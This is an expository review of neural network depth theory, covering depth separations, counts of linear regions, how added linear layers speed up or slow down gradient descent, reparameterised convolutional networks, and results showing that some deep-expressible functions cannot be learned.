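Telgarsky's sawtooth has a slope of $2^k$. With ten hidden layers, moving the input by about a thousandth takes the output from 0 to 1. Image files usually store a pixel's brightness as one of 256 values, so if the input were that brightness, most of the oscillation would happen between those values, at inputs that never occur. Daniely's sine goes through $d^3$ full cycles as the inner product moves from −1 to 1, which is a million for vectors with 100 entries.

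In *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (2019), Safran worked with Eldan and Shamir, the two researchers behind the radial construction, to study radial functions whose slope never exceeds 1, on inputs no further than 1 from the origin. They proved that, for any fixed accuracy, a two-layer network can approximate every such function with a width polynomial in the number of inputs. The exponential gap between two layers and three therefore disappears for these functions, and it returns only if the required accuracy becomes finer as the number of inputs grows. They concluded that separating two layers from three for functions with bounded slopes and fixed accuracy would take fundamentally different techniques, if it was possible at all.

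Their theorem guarantees that a width of $(d/\varepsilon)^{c/\varepsilon^9}$ is enough, for some constant $c$. With an error of 0.5, the exponent is already $512c$. So the theorem removes a proof that shallow networks must be impractically large for these functions, but it doesn't show that shallow networks of a practical size would work.

Telgarsky's construction also depends on precise weights. Halving both output weights of the tent map reduces its height to 1/2. Applying the map again then changes nothing, because its outputs all lie between 0 and 1/2, and it returns values in that range unchanged. The network therefore has only two linear pieces, however many layers it has. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) makes the general point that repeating a simple map can produce very different behaviour after a slight change in its weights.

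### How many pieces do trained networks have?

At the start of training, deep networks typically have far fewer linear pieces than depth allows. With several inputs, the pieces are regions of the input space, and a ReLU network computes a single linear function on each. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a line of fixed length is proportional to the number of units, so it does not grow exponentially with depth.

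The reason is that a unit creates a new boundary wherever its input crosses the value at which it switches on. A unit creates many boundaries only if its input crosses that value many times, as in the sawtooth. That requires either very steep functions or a carefully chosen switching point for each unit, and random weights rarely provide either. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and constants of Telgarsky's network, most of the teeth disappeared.

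Training did not change the number of regions much. Fully connected networks were trained on MNIST until they classified 95% to 98% of test digits correctly. The number of regions along lines through the origin and a training example started very close to the number of units, fell slightly, rose again, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value.

*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019), a follow-up, counted regions on flat planes through the input space. The count was about half the square of the number of units, whatever the depth. That is about 1,800 regions for a network with three hidden layers of 20 units, while a shallow network with 60 units typically has 1,831. If every layer of the deep network split every existing region as finely as possible, it could have up to 9.4 million. The counts stayed far below the maximum even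 when Hanin and Rolnick trained networks to memorise random data, a task on which more regions should have helped.

Their theorem does not guarantee this during training, because it assumes that the gradients inside the network stay bounded. The evidence for that part of the argument has to come from the experiments.

Hanin and Rolnick connect their findings with Ba and Caruana's shallow students, and suggest that current methods may be unable to use the full power of deep networks. Their findings weaken one version of the argument from representational power, because ordinary trained networks evidently don't succeed by producing exponentially many regions. But two networks with the same number of regions can compute very different functions. The boundaries of a deep network's regions bend, whereas each unit of a shallow network adds one straight boundary. Equal counts therefore don't show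 that a shallow network of the same size could have done the same job.

### Why there are few separations for deeper networks

Telgarsky thought it natural to expect that, for every $k$, some functions of many inputs would separate networks with $k$ layers from networks with $k+1$. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, explained why such results are hard to prove beyond a small constant depth. A proof would also settle old open problems about threshold circuits, which are networks whose inputs are bits and whose units output 0 or 1.

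*Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021) studies "benign" functions, which a computer can evaluate efficiently and whose slope grows at most polynomially with the number of inputs. It shows that if no depth-6 network of polynomial size can approximate a certain benign function, then no threshold circuit of polynomial size and depth 4 can compute a version of that function written in bits. This is because adding two layers to such a circuit would produce a depth-6 network that approximates the function. Proving the limit on networks would therefore also prove a limit on circuits of a kind that complexity theorists have long been unable to prove. A result from the 1990s, the natural-proofs barrier, shows that the usual style of argument cannot prove such limits if certain widely used assumptions in cryptography are true.

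The existing separations avoid this obstacle in two ways. Telgarsky's sawtooth oscillates exponentially fast as its input moves from 0 to 1, which is impossible when the inputs are bits, because a bit has no values between 0 and 1. The results of Eldan and Shamir and of Daniely compare only networks with two and three layers.

The barrier limits what people can prove, but it gives no reason to think that more layers add no power. The lack of proven separations between, say, 10 and 50 layers for well-behaved functions is therefore poor evidence that deep networks are better because they are easier to train.

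## 2018 to 2020: when added layers speed up training

Depth separations concern what networks can express, not how well they train. Testing whether depth makes training easier requires networks in which extra layers add no expressive power.

Linear networks, which have no activation function, meet that condition. With $N$ layers they compute $W_N\cdots W_1x$, and they can express the same functions at every depth unless a hidden layer is narrow enough to restrict the product. If a deeper one trains faster, the reason must be how gradient descent moves the weights. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) therefore calls these networks a tractable model of how depth affects learning. They would do badly on most real tasks because they can express only linear functions.

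*On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (Arora, Cohen and Hazan, 2018) used linear networks to show that depth can speed up training. The baseline has depth 1, meaning a single layer of weights and no hidden layer.

### Adding a single number

Suppose a model predicts $w\cdot x$, where $w$ is a list of weights, and let $g$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to $w$. Now write $w$ as $w_1w_2$, where $w_1$ is a list of the same length and $w_2$ is a single number. By the chain rule, the gradient is $w_2\,g$ for $w_1$ and $w_1\cdot g$ for $w_2$. One step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

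$$w_1 \leftarrow w_1-\eta\,w_2\,g,\qquad w_2\leftarrow w_2-\eta\,(w_1\cdot g)$$

Multiplying the new values and ignoring the term in $\eta^2$, which is tiny when steps are small, gives

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,w_2^2\,g-\eta\,(w_1\cdot g)\,w_1$$

Ordinary gradient descent on $w$ would subtract only $\eta g$. With the extra number, Arora and colleagues get an adaptive learning rate of $\eta w_2^2$, which changes with $w_2$. They also get a new term, which is a multiple of $w$ because $w_1=w/w_2$. If the weights start near zero, $w$ is roughly a weighted sum of all the gradients so far, so the new term adds past gradients to the current step. This is a form of momentum, which some optimisation methods include deliberately to build up speed in a consistent direction.

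### The rule for any depth

For a linear network with $N$ layers and one output, the product of all the layers changes at each step as follows:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\|w\|^{2-2/N}\big(g+(N-1)\,g_\parallel\big)$$

Here $\|w\|$ is the length of $w$, and $g_\parallel$ is the part of $g$ that points along $w$. The rule multiplies the whole gradient by $\|w\|^{2-2/N}$, and the part along $w$ by a further $N$. With three layers, the first factor is 0.0001 when $w$ has length 0.001, and 16 when it has length 8. Steps therefore start small and grow as $w$ moves away from zero.

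Both factors can be derived simply by giving every hidden layer a single unit. The first layer is then a list of weights, and every later layer is one number. If all the layers have the same norm, it is $\|w\|^{1/N}$. A change to one layer passes through the other $N-1$ layers, which multiply it by $\|w\|^{(N-1)/N}$. The gradient on that layer already contains the same factor, so the change in the product is scaled by its square, $\|w\|^{2-2/N}$. All $N$ layers can change the length of $w$, but only the first can change its direction, so the part of the gradient along $w$ counts $N$ times.

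The rule assumes that steps are small and that the layers start out balanced, meaning $W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1}=W_jW_j^\top$ for each pair of neighbouring layers. In the two-layer example, this condition is $w_2^2=\|w_1\|^2$. Cohen and Razin (2024) give a short proof in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* that balanced layers stay balanced when steps are very small. With two layers, $w_2^2$ and $\|w_1\|^2$ change at the same rate, proportional to $-2w_2(w_1\cdot g)$, so their difference stays constant. If all weights start near zero, this difference is small and matters less as the weights grow.

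The rule does not depend on the width of the hidden layers. An extra layer with one unit has the same effect as one with 100, so when an added layer speeds up training, it can do so with almost no extra computation per step.

Arora and colleagues also asked whether a regulariser (a term added to the loss) could have the same effect as the extra layers. They proved that no regulariser can if the network has one output and more than two layers, and the loss's gradient is continuous near $w=0$ and not zero there. The proof uses the fact that a gradient adds up to zero around any closed path, just as a walk that ends where it began has no net climb.

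Suppose the original gradient is constant, with length 1, and a path runs straight along its direction from a distance $R$ on one side of zero to a distance $R$ on the other, then returns along a half-circle. On the straight part the gradient is parallel to $w$, so the rule multiplies it by $N$. On the half-circle the extra part is at right angles to the path and contributes nothing. With three layers, the straight part adds $\tfrac{18}{7}R^{7/3}$ and the half-circle subtracts $2R^{7/3}$. The total is not zero, so these steps are not the gradient of any function. With two layers the contributions cancel, which is why the theorem requires more than two. The theorem shows that extra layers do something a penalty on $w$ cannot, but it does not show whether they speed up training.

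### Why extra layers can help

Arora and colleagues illustrate the speedup with two training examples, whose inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose the targets are 10 and 1. The model has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and with a fourth-power loss, training minimises

$$L=\tfrac14(u-10)^4+\tfrac14(v-1)^4$$

Plain gradient descent updates each weight independently. A step multiplies the error $u-10$ by $1-\eta(u-10)^2$. This error starts near −10, so it grows unless the learning rate $\eta$ is below 0.02. The same learning rate applies to $v$, whose error is only about 1, so each step reduces that error by less than 2%, and the percentage falls as the error shrinks.

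Adding a layer makes $N=2$. While $v$ is small, $w$ points almost entirely along $u$ and has length close to $u$. The rule then multiplies the error in $u$ by $1-2\eta\,u(10-u)^2$ at each step. The quantity $u(10-u)^2$ is largest at $u=10/3$, where it is about 148, so $\eta$ must be below about 0.0068 to keep the multiplier above −1. This limit is stricter than before. But once $u$ is close to 10, $w$ also has length about 10, and $v$ moves at an effective rate of about 0.068, more than three times the limit for plain gradient descent.

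The limit of 0.0068 is only a heuristic. A step that takes $u$ past 10 makes the next step larger, and training can then diverge. Halving the learning rate prevents $u$ from overshooting and gives $v$ an effective rate of 0.034. Plain gradient descent overshoots at rates above 0.01. At these rates, $v$ takes about 5,000 steps to get from zero to within 0.1 of its target without the extra layer. With two layers, it takes about 1,500 steps, counting from when $u$ is near 10.

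With squared loss, the large target does not require small steps on the other weight, because each step multiplies both errors by $1-\eta$, whatever their size.

Arora and colleagues derived a speedup of at least $y/(4\varepsilon)$ for a two-layer network when the first target, $y$, is much larger than the second. Here $\varepsilon$ is the first weight's initial size. The result requires starting weights roughly proportional to the targets and a learning rate that takes the first weight to its target in one step. The paper did not prove that depth speeds up training in general.

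### The experiments

Arora and colleagues' main test was to predict one number from 128 features of gas sensor readings, with 2,565 examples. Most of the networks had one unit in each hidden layer, so each extra layer added a single weight. They first checked the rule by applying it to a model with one layer. Its training loss closely followed that of real networks with two and three layers, even though those networks were trained with steps that were not infinitely small and their layers were only roughly balanced.

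They then chose the best learning rate separately for each depth. The deeper networks trained slightly more slowly with squared loss but much faster with fourth-power loss. The speedup is direct evidence for the weak form of the training-ease claim, which test accuracy could not provide, because the networks could all express the same functions and the measure was training loss.

With fourth-power loss, a three-layer network trained by plain gradient descent also beat a one-layer model trained with AdaGrad or AdaDelta, two methods that adapt the learning rate during training. Adam, a more popular method that also uses momentum, was considerably faster than adding layers. Combining Adam with extra layers was faster still, but that comparison used Adam's default learning rate rather than one tuned for each depth.

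More layers did not always help. When the weights started near zero, a network with four layers made no visible progress for about 65,000 steps, and one with eight layers had made none after 100,000 steps at any learning rate tried. The weights had a typical starting size of 0.01, and the product of eight such numbers is $10^{-16}$, so the factor $\|w\|^{2-2/N}$ made the steps extremely small. Adding 1 to the diagonal entries of each starting matrix, so that each layer began by roughly copying its input, let both networks make progress immediately and train faster than the one-layer model.

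The last test used a small convolutional network with ReLUs, trained on MNIST. Arora and colleagues replaced each of its two fully connected weight matrices with a product of two matrices, wide enough not to restrict what the network could express. This added about 250,000 parameters to the original 1.6 million, or roughly 15%, and training loss fell much faster. The speedup remained when they tuned the learning rate for each version and varied the starting size of the new weights. Unlike Ba and Caruana's extra linear layer, which cut the number of weights, this change increased it, so a smaller network can't explain the speedup. They still expected extra layers to speed up training of non-linear networks in some settings and not in others.

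### Squared loss and the cost of depth

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, had already studied linear networks with squared loss, and concluded that depth slows training by a limited amount. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the starting weights line up suitably from layer to layer, training splits into independent problems. In each one, the network has to bring a number $u$, the product of one number from each layer, up to a target strength $s$. If all the layers contribute equally,

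$$\tau\,\frac{du}{dt}=N\,u^{2-2/N}\,(s-u)$$

where $\tau$ is 1 divided by the learning rate. (Saxe and colleagues count layers of neurons, so their figures for depth are one higher than those given here.) This matches the rule of Arora and colleagues for movement along $w$.

The factor $N$ would make deeper networks train faster at a fixed learning rate, but the best learning rate for deep networks shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$, which cancels that advantage. Deeper networks then start more slowly because $u^{2-2/N}$ is smaller for them when $u$ is small. When $u$ is 0.001, this term is 0.001 for two layers and approaches 0.000001 as the number of layers grows. The delay relative to two layers stays finite however many layers there are. It is on the order of $s/u_0$ steps, where $u_0$ is the starting value of $u$, so networks that start with a larger $u_0$ lose little time.

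Saxe and colleagues confirmed this by training linear networks with 2 to 99 layers on MNIST, choosing the best learning rate at each depth. The number of steps needed to reach a fixed training error rose with depth at first and then levelled off. Each step still took more computation in a deeper network.

Those networks started from specially aligned weights. With random weights scaled as Glorot and Bengio recommended, the number of training steps kept growing with depth. Such weights preserve the length of a typical signal, but the product of many random matrices stretches signals in a few directions and shrinks them in almost all others, so most of the information about errors never reaches the early layers. Starting from random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every signal, removed the growth. Pretraining also removed it, so it helped optimisation in these networks, though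 it may not have done so in the non-linear ones that Erhan and colleagues tested. At a depth of about six, the choice of starting weights made only a modest difference.

These results agree with the slight slowdown that Arora and colleagues found with squared loss. So the disagreement over whether depth helps linear networks comes largely from the choice of loss function, and fourth-power loss is rarely used in practice. The MNIST result is more relevant to ordinary tasks than the gas sensor results, but it comes from only one small network.

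### When depth makes an easy problem very slow

*Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) showed a much larger slowdown. In these networks every layer is a single number, so the network multiplies its input by $w_1w_2\cdots w_k$. Suppose this product should be −1 and the loss is $(w_1\cdots w_k+1)^2$. The problem is trivial with one layer, but Shamir proved that with $k$ layers, gradient descent from standard starting weights needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with $k$. For random starts this holds with overwhelming probability. A similar upper bound shows that the result is nearly exact.

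The gradient on each weight contains the product of all the others. If the weights are drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, their average size is about 0.8. The average size of a product of 49 of them is about 0.00002, so the weights of a 50-layer network hardly change. Starting every weight near 1 avoids the problem at first. But to get from 1 to −1, the product has to pass through zero, and on the way there all the weights shrink together until the gradients are tiny. Training is then very slow until one weight becomes negative.

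Shamir presents this result as a contrast to the speedup that Arora and colleagues found, and it refutes any claim that extra layers always make training easier. It is less clear how far the result applies to wider networks, because a matrix can usually change into another without passing through zero, while a single number has to pass through zero to change sign.

To check, Shamir trained products of two to eight matrices, each 25 by 25, to equal the negative of the identity matrix. The number of steps still seemed to grow exponentially with depth when the weights started at ordinary random values or very close to the identity, but not when they started near the identity with more random noise. Tests on other loss functions suggested that exponential slowdowns were "not particularly common". As with the stalled eight-layer network, extra layers can help or ruin training depending on where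 the weights start.

### Deep networks that missed a perfect fit

Non-linear networks provide further evidence against the idea that deeper networks are easier to train. *Representational Capacity of Deep Neural Networks* compared fully connected networks with one, three or five hidden layers and almost equal parameter counts, using data generated by networks with random weights. The shallow networks beat the deep ones with every optimiser. There were more numbers to fit than parameters, so memorisation was unlikely.

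This table shows the deep network's error divided by the shallow network's, for networks with about 27,000 parameters. Under "swapped data", each network learned from data made by the other. Under "same data", both learned from data made by the deep network. The "same data" ratios are calculated from the errors in the study.

| Optimiser | 3 hidden layers, swapped data | 5 hidden layers, swapped data | 3 hidden layers, same data | 5 hidden layers, same data |
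|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 2.6 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| AdaDelta | 11 | 28 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| RMSprop | 59 | 138 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Conjugate gradient | 115 | 278 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The huge ratios for swapped data are probably due more to the deep network's width than to its training. With three hidden layers, it has only 49 units per layer, so its 150 outputs can vary in only 49 independent ways, while those of the shallow network that made the data, which has 60 hidden units, can vary in 60. The deep network therefore probably can't fit the data, however well it trains. That would also explain why its errors with RMSprop and conjugate gradient, the two best optimisers, were almost the same. The ratio with RMSprop fell from 140 to 26 as the networks grew from about 3,000 to 300,000 parameters.

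The comparison on the same data is fairer and more informative. The deep network was capable of fitting that data perfectly, yet it usually ended with a higher error than a shallow network of the same size, so the difference must come from optimisation. Even the weak form of the training-ease claim therefore fails for these networks. But they had no residual connections or normalisation, and all the optimisers ran at their default settings, which may suit some depths better than others. Data generated by random networks may also be quite unlike speech or photographs.

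### Depth in very wide non-linear networks

*A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (Agarwal, Awasthi and Kale, 2020) gave a theoretical reason why depth might help non-linear networks train. Gradient descent is slow when a network represents two training inputs almost identically but must produce different outputs for them. The usual measure of this difficulty is the condition number, the ratio of training speed in the fastest direction to that in the slowest. Its best possible value is 1.

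They assume that the activation function is shifted and scaled so that its output has mean 0 and variance 1 when its input follows a standard bell curve. Let the overlap between two inputs be their inner product after rescaling, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. In an extremely wide network with random weights, every layer pulls the inputs further apart. If the overlap starts no higher than $1-\delta$, then after $L$ layers it is at most

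$$1-\delta\left(1+\tfrac{\mu}{2}\right)^L$$

until this bound reaches about one half, and each later layer then multiplies the bound by $1-\mu/2$. The number μ measures how non-linear the activation function is, from 0 for a straight line to at most 1. With μ = 0.5 and inputs that overlap by 0.99, 18 layers are enough to bring the overlap down to one half, and ten more bring it below 0.03.

The condition number therefore approaches 1 exponentially fast as layers are added. Beyond a certain depth, the number of training steps depends only on the accuracy required, not on how similar the inputs were. This benefit comes from the non-linear units, so it is separate from the speedup in linear networks, where μ is 0.

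The theorem applies to networks so wide that training barely changes how they represent their inputs. It is also about fitting the training set, and a network that treats every pair of inputs as unrelated has little basis for predicting the outputs for new ones. Balduzzi and colleagues had argued that deep networks are harder to train because of a similar loss of correlation, between gradients at different inputs. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, Agarwal and colleagues found that a normalised ReLU trained a 32-layer network faster than batch normalisation did, but needed very small learning rates, around 0.00001. This is better evidence for their activation function than for depth, because the networks they compared were equally deep.

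### Layers that merge after training

Engineers can merge extra linear layers into their neighbours after training, as they could with Ba and Caruana's, without changing what the network computes. So if the layers help only during training, engineers can add them for training and merge them afterwards.

ExpandNets, a method from around the same time, did this for convolutional layers. *DO-Conv* (2020) notes that ExpandNets had shown a benefit only for compact networks, which perform much worse than mainstream ones. DO-Conv adds another linear step to each convolutional layer and folds it into the layer's filters after training. *Boosting Pruned Networks with Linear Over-parameterization* (2022) uses the idea to repair networks after pruning, which removes some of their units to save computation. It expands each remaining layer into several linear ones, trains the network further and then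 contracts it again. This training also encourages the network to preserve the similarities between examples, so the extra layers may not account for all of the benefit.

Parallel branches can also merge, as they do in ParNet. *RepVGG* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used the same pairing of 3 by 3 and 1 by 1 filters, and added a direct copy of the input where the sizes match. A 1 by 1 filter is the same as a 3 by 3 filter that is zero except at the centre, and copying the input is the same as applying a 1 by 1 filter with a weight of 1. For example, with a single channel and no normalisation, a 3 by 3 filter with a centre of 0.5, a 1 by 1 filter of 0.2 and the copy merge into one 3 by 3 filter with a centre of 0.5 + 0.2 + 1 = 1.7.

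After merging, the network is a plain stack of 3 by 3 filters and ReLUs. Ding and colleagues reached more than 80% accuracy on ImageNet this way, which they believed no plain network had done before. One of their networks was more accurate than a 50-layer residual network and ran 83% faster. Plain networks can therefore express functions at least as accurate as those of some residual networks, even though they usually train to lower accuracy. Ding and colleagues argue that the branches help only with training, and adopt Veit and colleagues' view that branches let a deep network train like a collection of shallower ones.

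They also describe an earlier method, DiracNet, which builds the copy of the input into the formula for each filter instead of using a separate branch. On ImageNet, a 34-layer DiracNet reached 72.2% accuracy, compared with 72.8% for a residual network of similar size. Changing the formula for the filters was enough to bring a plain network close to a residual one in accuracy.

*Towards Efficient Visual Adaption via Structural Re-parameterization* (2023) describes earlier work that also used merging to help train very large filters and to prune networks without losing accuracy. The paper applies merging to small modules that adapt an existing vision network to a new task, including modules made of successive layers.

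These methods support the idea that redundant structure can make a network easier to train. But most of the evidence is test accuracy, which could also improve because extra linear layers can change which solution training finds. In RepVGG, each branch has its own batch normalisation during training, which may contribute to the benefit. *DO-Conv* raises the possibility that normalisation and redundant layers help for the same underlying reason. The merged networks keep all their non-linear layers, so their success doesn't show that a shallow network could replace them.

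## 2019 to 2021: functions deep networks can express but not learn

A depth separation proves that good weights exist for a deep network, but not that gradient descent can find them. In *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) argued that a strong separation can be a bad sign for training. Among the functions they studied, the less accurately the best shallow network can approximate a function, the less likely gradient descent is to learn it with a network of any depth.

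### Folding the Cantor set

The main example is the Cantor set. Its construction starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and removes the middle third, then removes the middle third of each of the two remaining intervals, and so on. After $n$ steps there are $2^n$ intervals, each $3^{-n}$ long. The task is to decide whether a number lies in one of these intervals or in a gap. Half the examples come from the intervals (label +1) and half from the gaps (label −1).

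A deep network can solve this by folding. The first block of layers stretches the left and right thirds to full length and lays one on top of the other. It also flags any number in the middle third as belonging to a gap. The remaining task is the same but one step shorter, and the next block handles both copies at once. For example, 0.2 lies in the left third, so the first block stretches it to 0.6. That is in the middle third, so the second block flags it. The network needs only $2n+1$ layers of at most 10 units each.

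A shallow network has to handle each gap separately. Its graph must fall below zero in every gap and rise above zero on both sides. With $m$ units, the graph has at most $m+1$ straight pieces. For 20 steps, a network with 41 layers and at most 400 units can do the task perfectly, while a shallow network needs at least 524,288 units even to get only the smallest gaps right. Much of the reduction in units comes from moderate depth, since 12 layers of 80 units are also enough.

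### Coarse and fine detail

So far this is Telgarsky's argument with a different function. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz added a way to record how much of the data depends on fine detail. Imagine a classifier that knows only the first $j$ steps and answers +1 for every number in the intervals left at that point. The approximation curve $P(j)$ is the share of examples it gets right:

$$P(j)=\frac12+\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{j}p_i$$

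Here $p_i$ is the share of the gap examples from gaps opened at step $i$. If there are five steps and the gap examples are spread evenly over them, the curve rises by 10 percentage points per step, from 60% after the first to 100% after the fifth. If all the gap examples come from the last step, the curve stays at 50% for four steps and then jumps to 100%.

When the curve rises early, networks with few layers can do fairly well. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that $2j+2$ layers of 10 units are enough to reduce the error to $1-P(j)$.

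When the curve stays flat until the end, a shallow network can't approximate the function even roughly. Suppose there are 20 steps and all the gap examples come from the last one. After 19 steps there are 524,288 intervals, each with equal shares of +1 and −1 examples. A shallow network with 1,000 units can change its answer at most 1,001 times, so it gives a single answer throughout almost every interval and gets at least 49.9% of all the examples wrong.

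### Why the gradient vanishes

The same flat curve causes trouble for gradient descent. Before training, each unit switches on or off at more or less random places. The intervals left after $n'$ steps have a total length of $(2/3)^{n'}$, so as $n'$ grows, a random switching point becomes very unlikely to fall inside one. For a network with $t$ layers of width $k$, the chance that any unit switches inside any interval is at most $\delta$ once

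$$n' > \frac{\log(4tk^2/\delta)}{\log(3/2)}$$

The network is then linear on each interval. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz use the hinge loss, $\max(1-y\,N(x),\,0)$, where $y$ is the label and $N(x)$ the network's output. Their starting weights keep the output between −1 and 1, so the gradient for a weight $w$ is the average of $-y\,\partial N/\partial w$. On a single interval, $\partial N/\partial w$ has the form $ax+b$, so the average is

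$$-\big(a\,\mathbb{E}[xy]+b\,\mathbb{E}[y]\big)$$

If all the gap examples come from later steps, the interval holds equal shares of both labels, and the average position of each label is the interval's centre, so both terms are zero. More generally, no weight has an expected gradient larger than $5\,(P(n')-\tfrac12)$, and the starting network's error is at least $(\tfrac32-P(n'))(1-P(n'))$. With a flat curve, the gradient is zero and the error is one half.

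Gradient descent on the full distribution therefore never changes the weights. Training on random batches would change them a little, because the cancellation is not exact in a small sample. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue, without proof, that these small changes wouldn't help, because the loss is extremely flat for almost all settings of the weights.

The theorem needs very fine detail. For ten layers of 100 units and a 1% chance of failure, $n'$ must be at least 44. The intervals are then about $10^{-21}$ long, far too short for ordinary 64-bit arithmetic to resolve near 1.

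Its starting point is also peculiar. Every unit begins with a constant of 1/2 and weights too small to outweigh it, so all the units are on for every input and the whole network starts out linear. The two labels then cancel for coarse data too, and the expected gradient is zero for any curve. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz note that a similar result holds for smaller constants, which let units switch on or off between 0 and 1, so that the curve can make a difference. Still, their experiments are better evidence that coarse data is easier to learn.

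### Training on fractals

Most of these experiments used shapes in the plane. The two-dimensional Cantor set starts from a square, and each step replaces every remaining rectangle with four smaller ones in its corners, so five steps leave 1,024 rectangles. The researchers trained fully connected networks on 50,000 examples for a million steps with Adam, tried several learning rates, and recorded the best accuracy each network reached on 5,000 test examples. They did the same for three other fractals, and for each fractal they tried six mixes of gap examples, from coarse to fine. The table gives the best accuracy at any width up to 400. Guessing would score 50%.

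| Fractal | Copies per step | Coarsest mix, 1 hidden layer | Coarsest mix, 5 hidden layers | Finest mix, 5 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierpinski triangle | 3 | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| Two-dimensional Cantor set | 4 | 74% | 99% | 78% |
| Pentaflake | 5 | 76% | 90% | 56% |
| Vicsek | 5 | 68% | 86% | 59% |

On coarse data, depth clearly helped, even between networks of similar size. On the Cantor set, five hidden layers of 20 units (about 1,800 parameters) reached 87% accuracy, while one hidden layer of 400 units (about 1,600 parameters) reached 74%. It is hard to tell whether the shallow network lacked expressive power or trained badly. Going from 100 units to 400 raised its accuracy by only one point, so it may not have been using all the units it had.

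On fine data, the deep networks did much worse on every fractal except the Sierpinski triangle. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz suggest that the triangle is easier because it has relatively few pieces, with three copies per step (243 pieces after five steps).

The deep networks were expressive enough to handle the fine data. With layers of 200 units, the five-layer network got 99% right on the coarsest Cantor mix, where each of the five steps supplies a tenth of all examples. Any other mix gives a step at most half of the examples, which is five times as many, so the error can grow at most fivefold. The same weights would therefore score above 90% on any mix, yet training the same architecture on the finest one reached only 71%. The shortfall must come from training or generalisation, and without training accuracy there is no way to separate them.

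### The 2021 theorem

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz generalized their finding into a conjecture that gradient descent will fail at any depth on data where shallow networks can barely beat guessing. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues proved a version of this conjecture in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021).

The theorem depends on weak approximation. A class of networks weakly approximates a sequence of increasingly difficult targets $f_1, f_2, \dots$ if there is a polynomial $p$ such that, for every $n$, some network in the class has a hinge loss of at most $1-1/p(n)$ on $f_n$. A network that always outputs 0 has a hinge loss of exactly 1. The improvement over that baseline may shrink as $n$ grows, but not exponentially fast.

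If three-layer networks (two hidden layers) cannot do this, gradient descent cannot learn the targets either, no matter how deep the network is. After any polynomial number of steps, the loss is still almost exactly its initial value.

The proof looks at one weight $\theta_i$ at a time. While the output $g(x)$ of the network in training stays between −1 and 1, the gradient for that weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}=-\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[f_n(x)\,\frac{\partial g(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right]$$

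With ordinary starting weights, $\partial g/\partial\theta_i$ changes only gradually as the input changes. A three-layer network can approximate any such function by cutting the input space into small boxes. If no three-layer network correlates with the target, then $\partial g/\partial\theta_i$ can't correlate with it either, so the gradient is close to zero. The weights hardly move, and the same argument applies at the next step.

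Several assumptions limit the result:

- The inputs are uniform on a cube with a fixed number of dimensions $d$.
- Gradient descent uses exact gradients, averaged over all possible inputs. Malach and colleagues outline an extension to gradients with random noise, but not to ordinary training on sampled examples.
- The network in training has polynomially many parameters and a smooth activation function, so the theorem doesn't formally cover ReLUs. Malach and colleagues expected that it could.
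- The starting weights are of a standard kind, such as those of Glorot and Bengio.

The most restrictive condition is that three-layer networks must fail even when their width is $2d\,\alpha(n)^d$, where $\alpha$ grows faster than any polynomial. With ten inputs and $\alpha=1{,}000$, that is $2\times10^{31}$ units. Networks that wide can approximate any function whose slope grows only polynomially with $n$ by using enough boxes, so the theorem applies only to steeper targets. Malach and colleagues acknowledge that this steepness is what makes the targets unlearnable. A target may still be learnable if three-layer networks of this enormous width can approximate it but those of practical size cannot.

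### Telgarsky's function

Telgarsky's sawtooth is steep enough for the theorem to apply. Malach and colleagues turn it into labels by splitting the interval from 0 to 1 into $2^n$ equal parts and labeling them alternately +1 and −1. A ReLU network with $2n$ layers of two units can compute these labels exactly, but any network with at most $\sqrt n$ layers and polynomial width does almost no better than guessing. For $n=100$, a network with ten layers of 100 units can't get the loss below 0.9999. By the theorem, gradient descent cannot learn the labels even in a network deep enough to represent them.

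Malach and colleagues argue that rescaling the gradients to make training work is impractical, because they are so small that a computer would round them to zero.

So the best-known proof that deep networks are more powerful involves a function that this kind of training can't find.

Training can sometimes make use of folding. In *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023) forced each layer to compute a tent whose peak could move, so that a network with $d$ layers always had $2^d$ pieces. Gradient descent first adjusted only the peaks, then trained all the weights freely. The targets were four smooth curves, such as $x^3$ and part of a sine wave, and the networks had five hidden layers of four units. The best of 30 runs had a squared error between 25 and 900 times lower than the best run from ordinary random weights.

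This supports the view that random starting weights leave much of a deep network's power unused. But the extra power made little difference on a practical task. When Milkert and colleagues used their method in the final layers of an image classifier, the classifier was ahead of the ordinary version early in training on ImageNet but finished with about the same accuracy.

### Parity and statistical queries

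Malach and colleagues' second theorem covers a much wider range of algorithms, those that fit the statistical-query model Michael Kearns introduced in 1993. In this model, a learner queries averages over the data, such as how often two inputs agree when the label is +1, instead of seeing individual examples. The answers may be off by a small tolerance. Gradient descent fits the model if small errors in the gradient are allowed, because a gradient is an average over the data.

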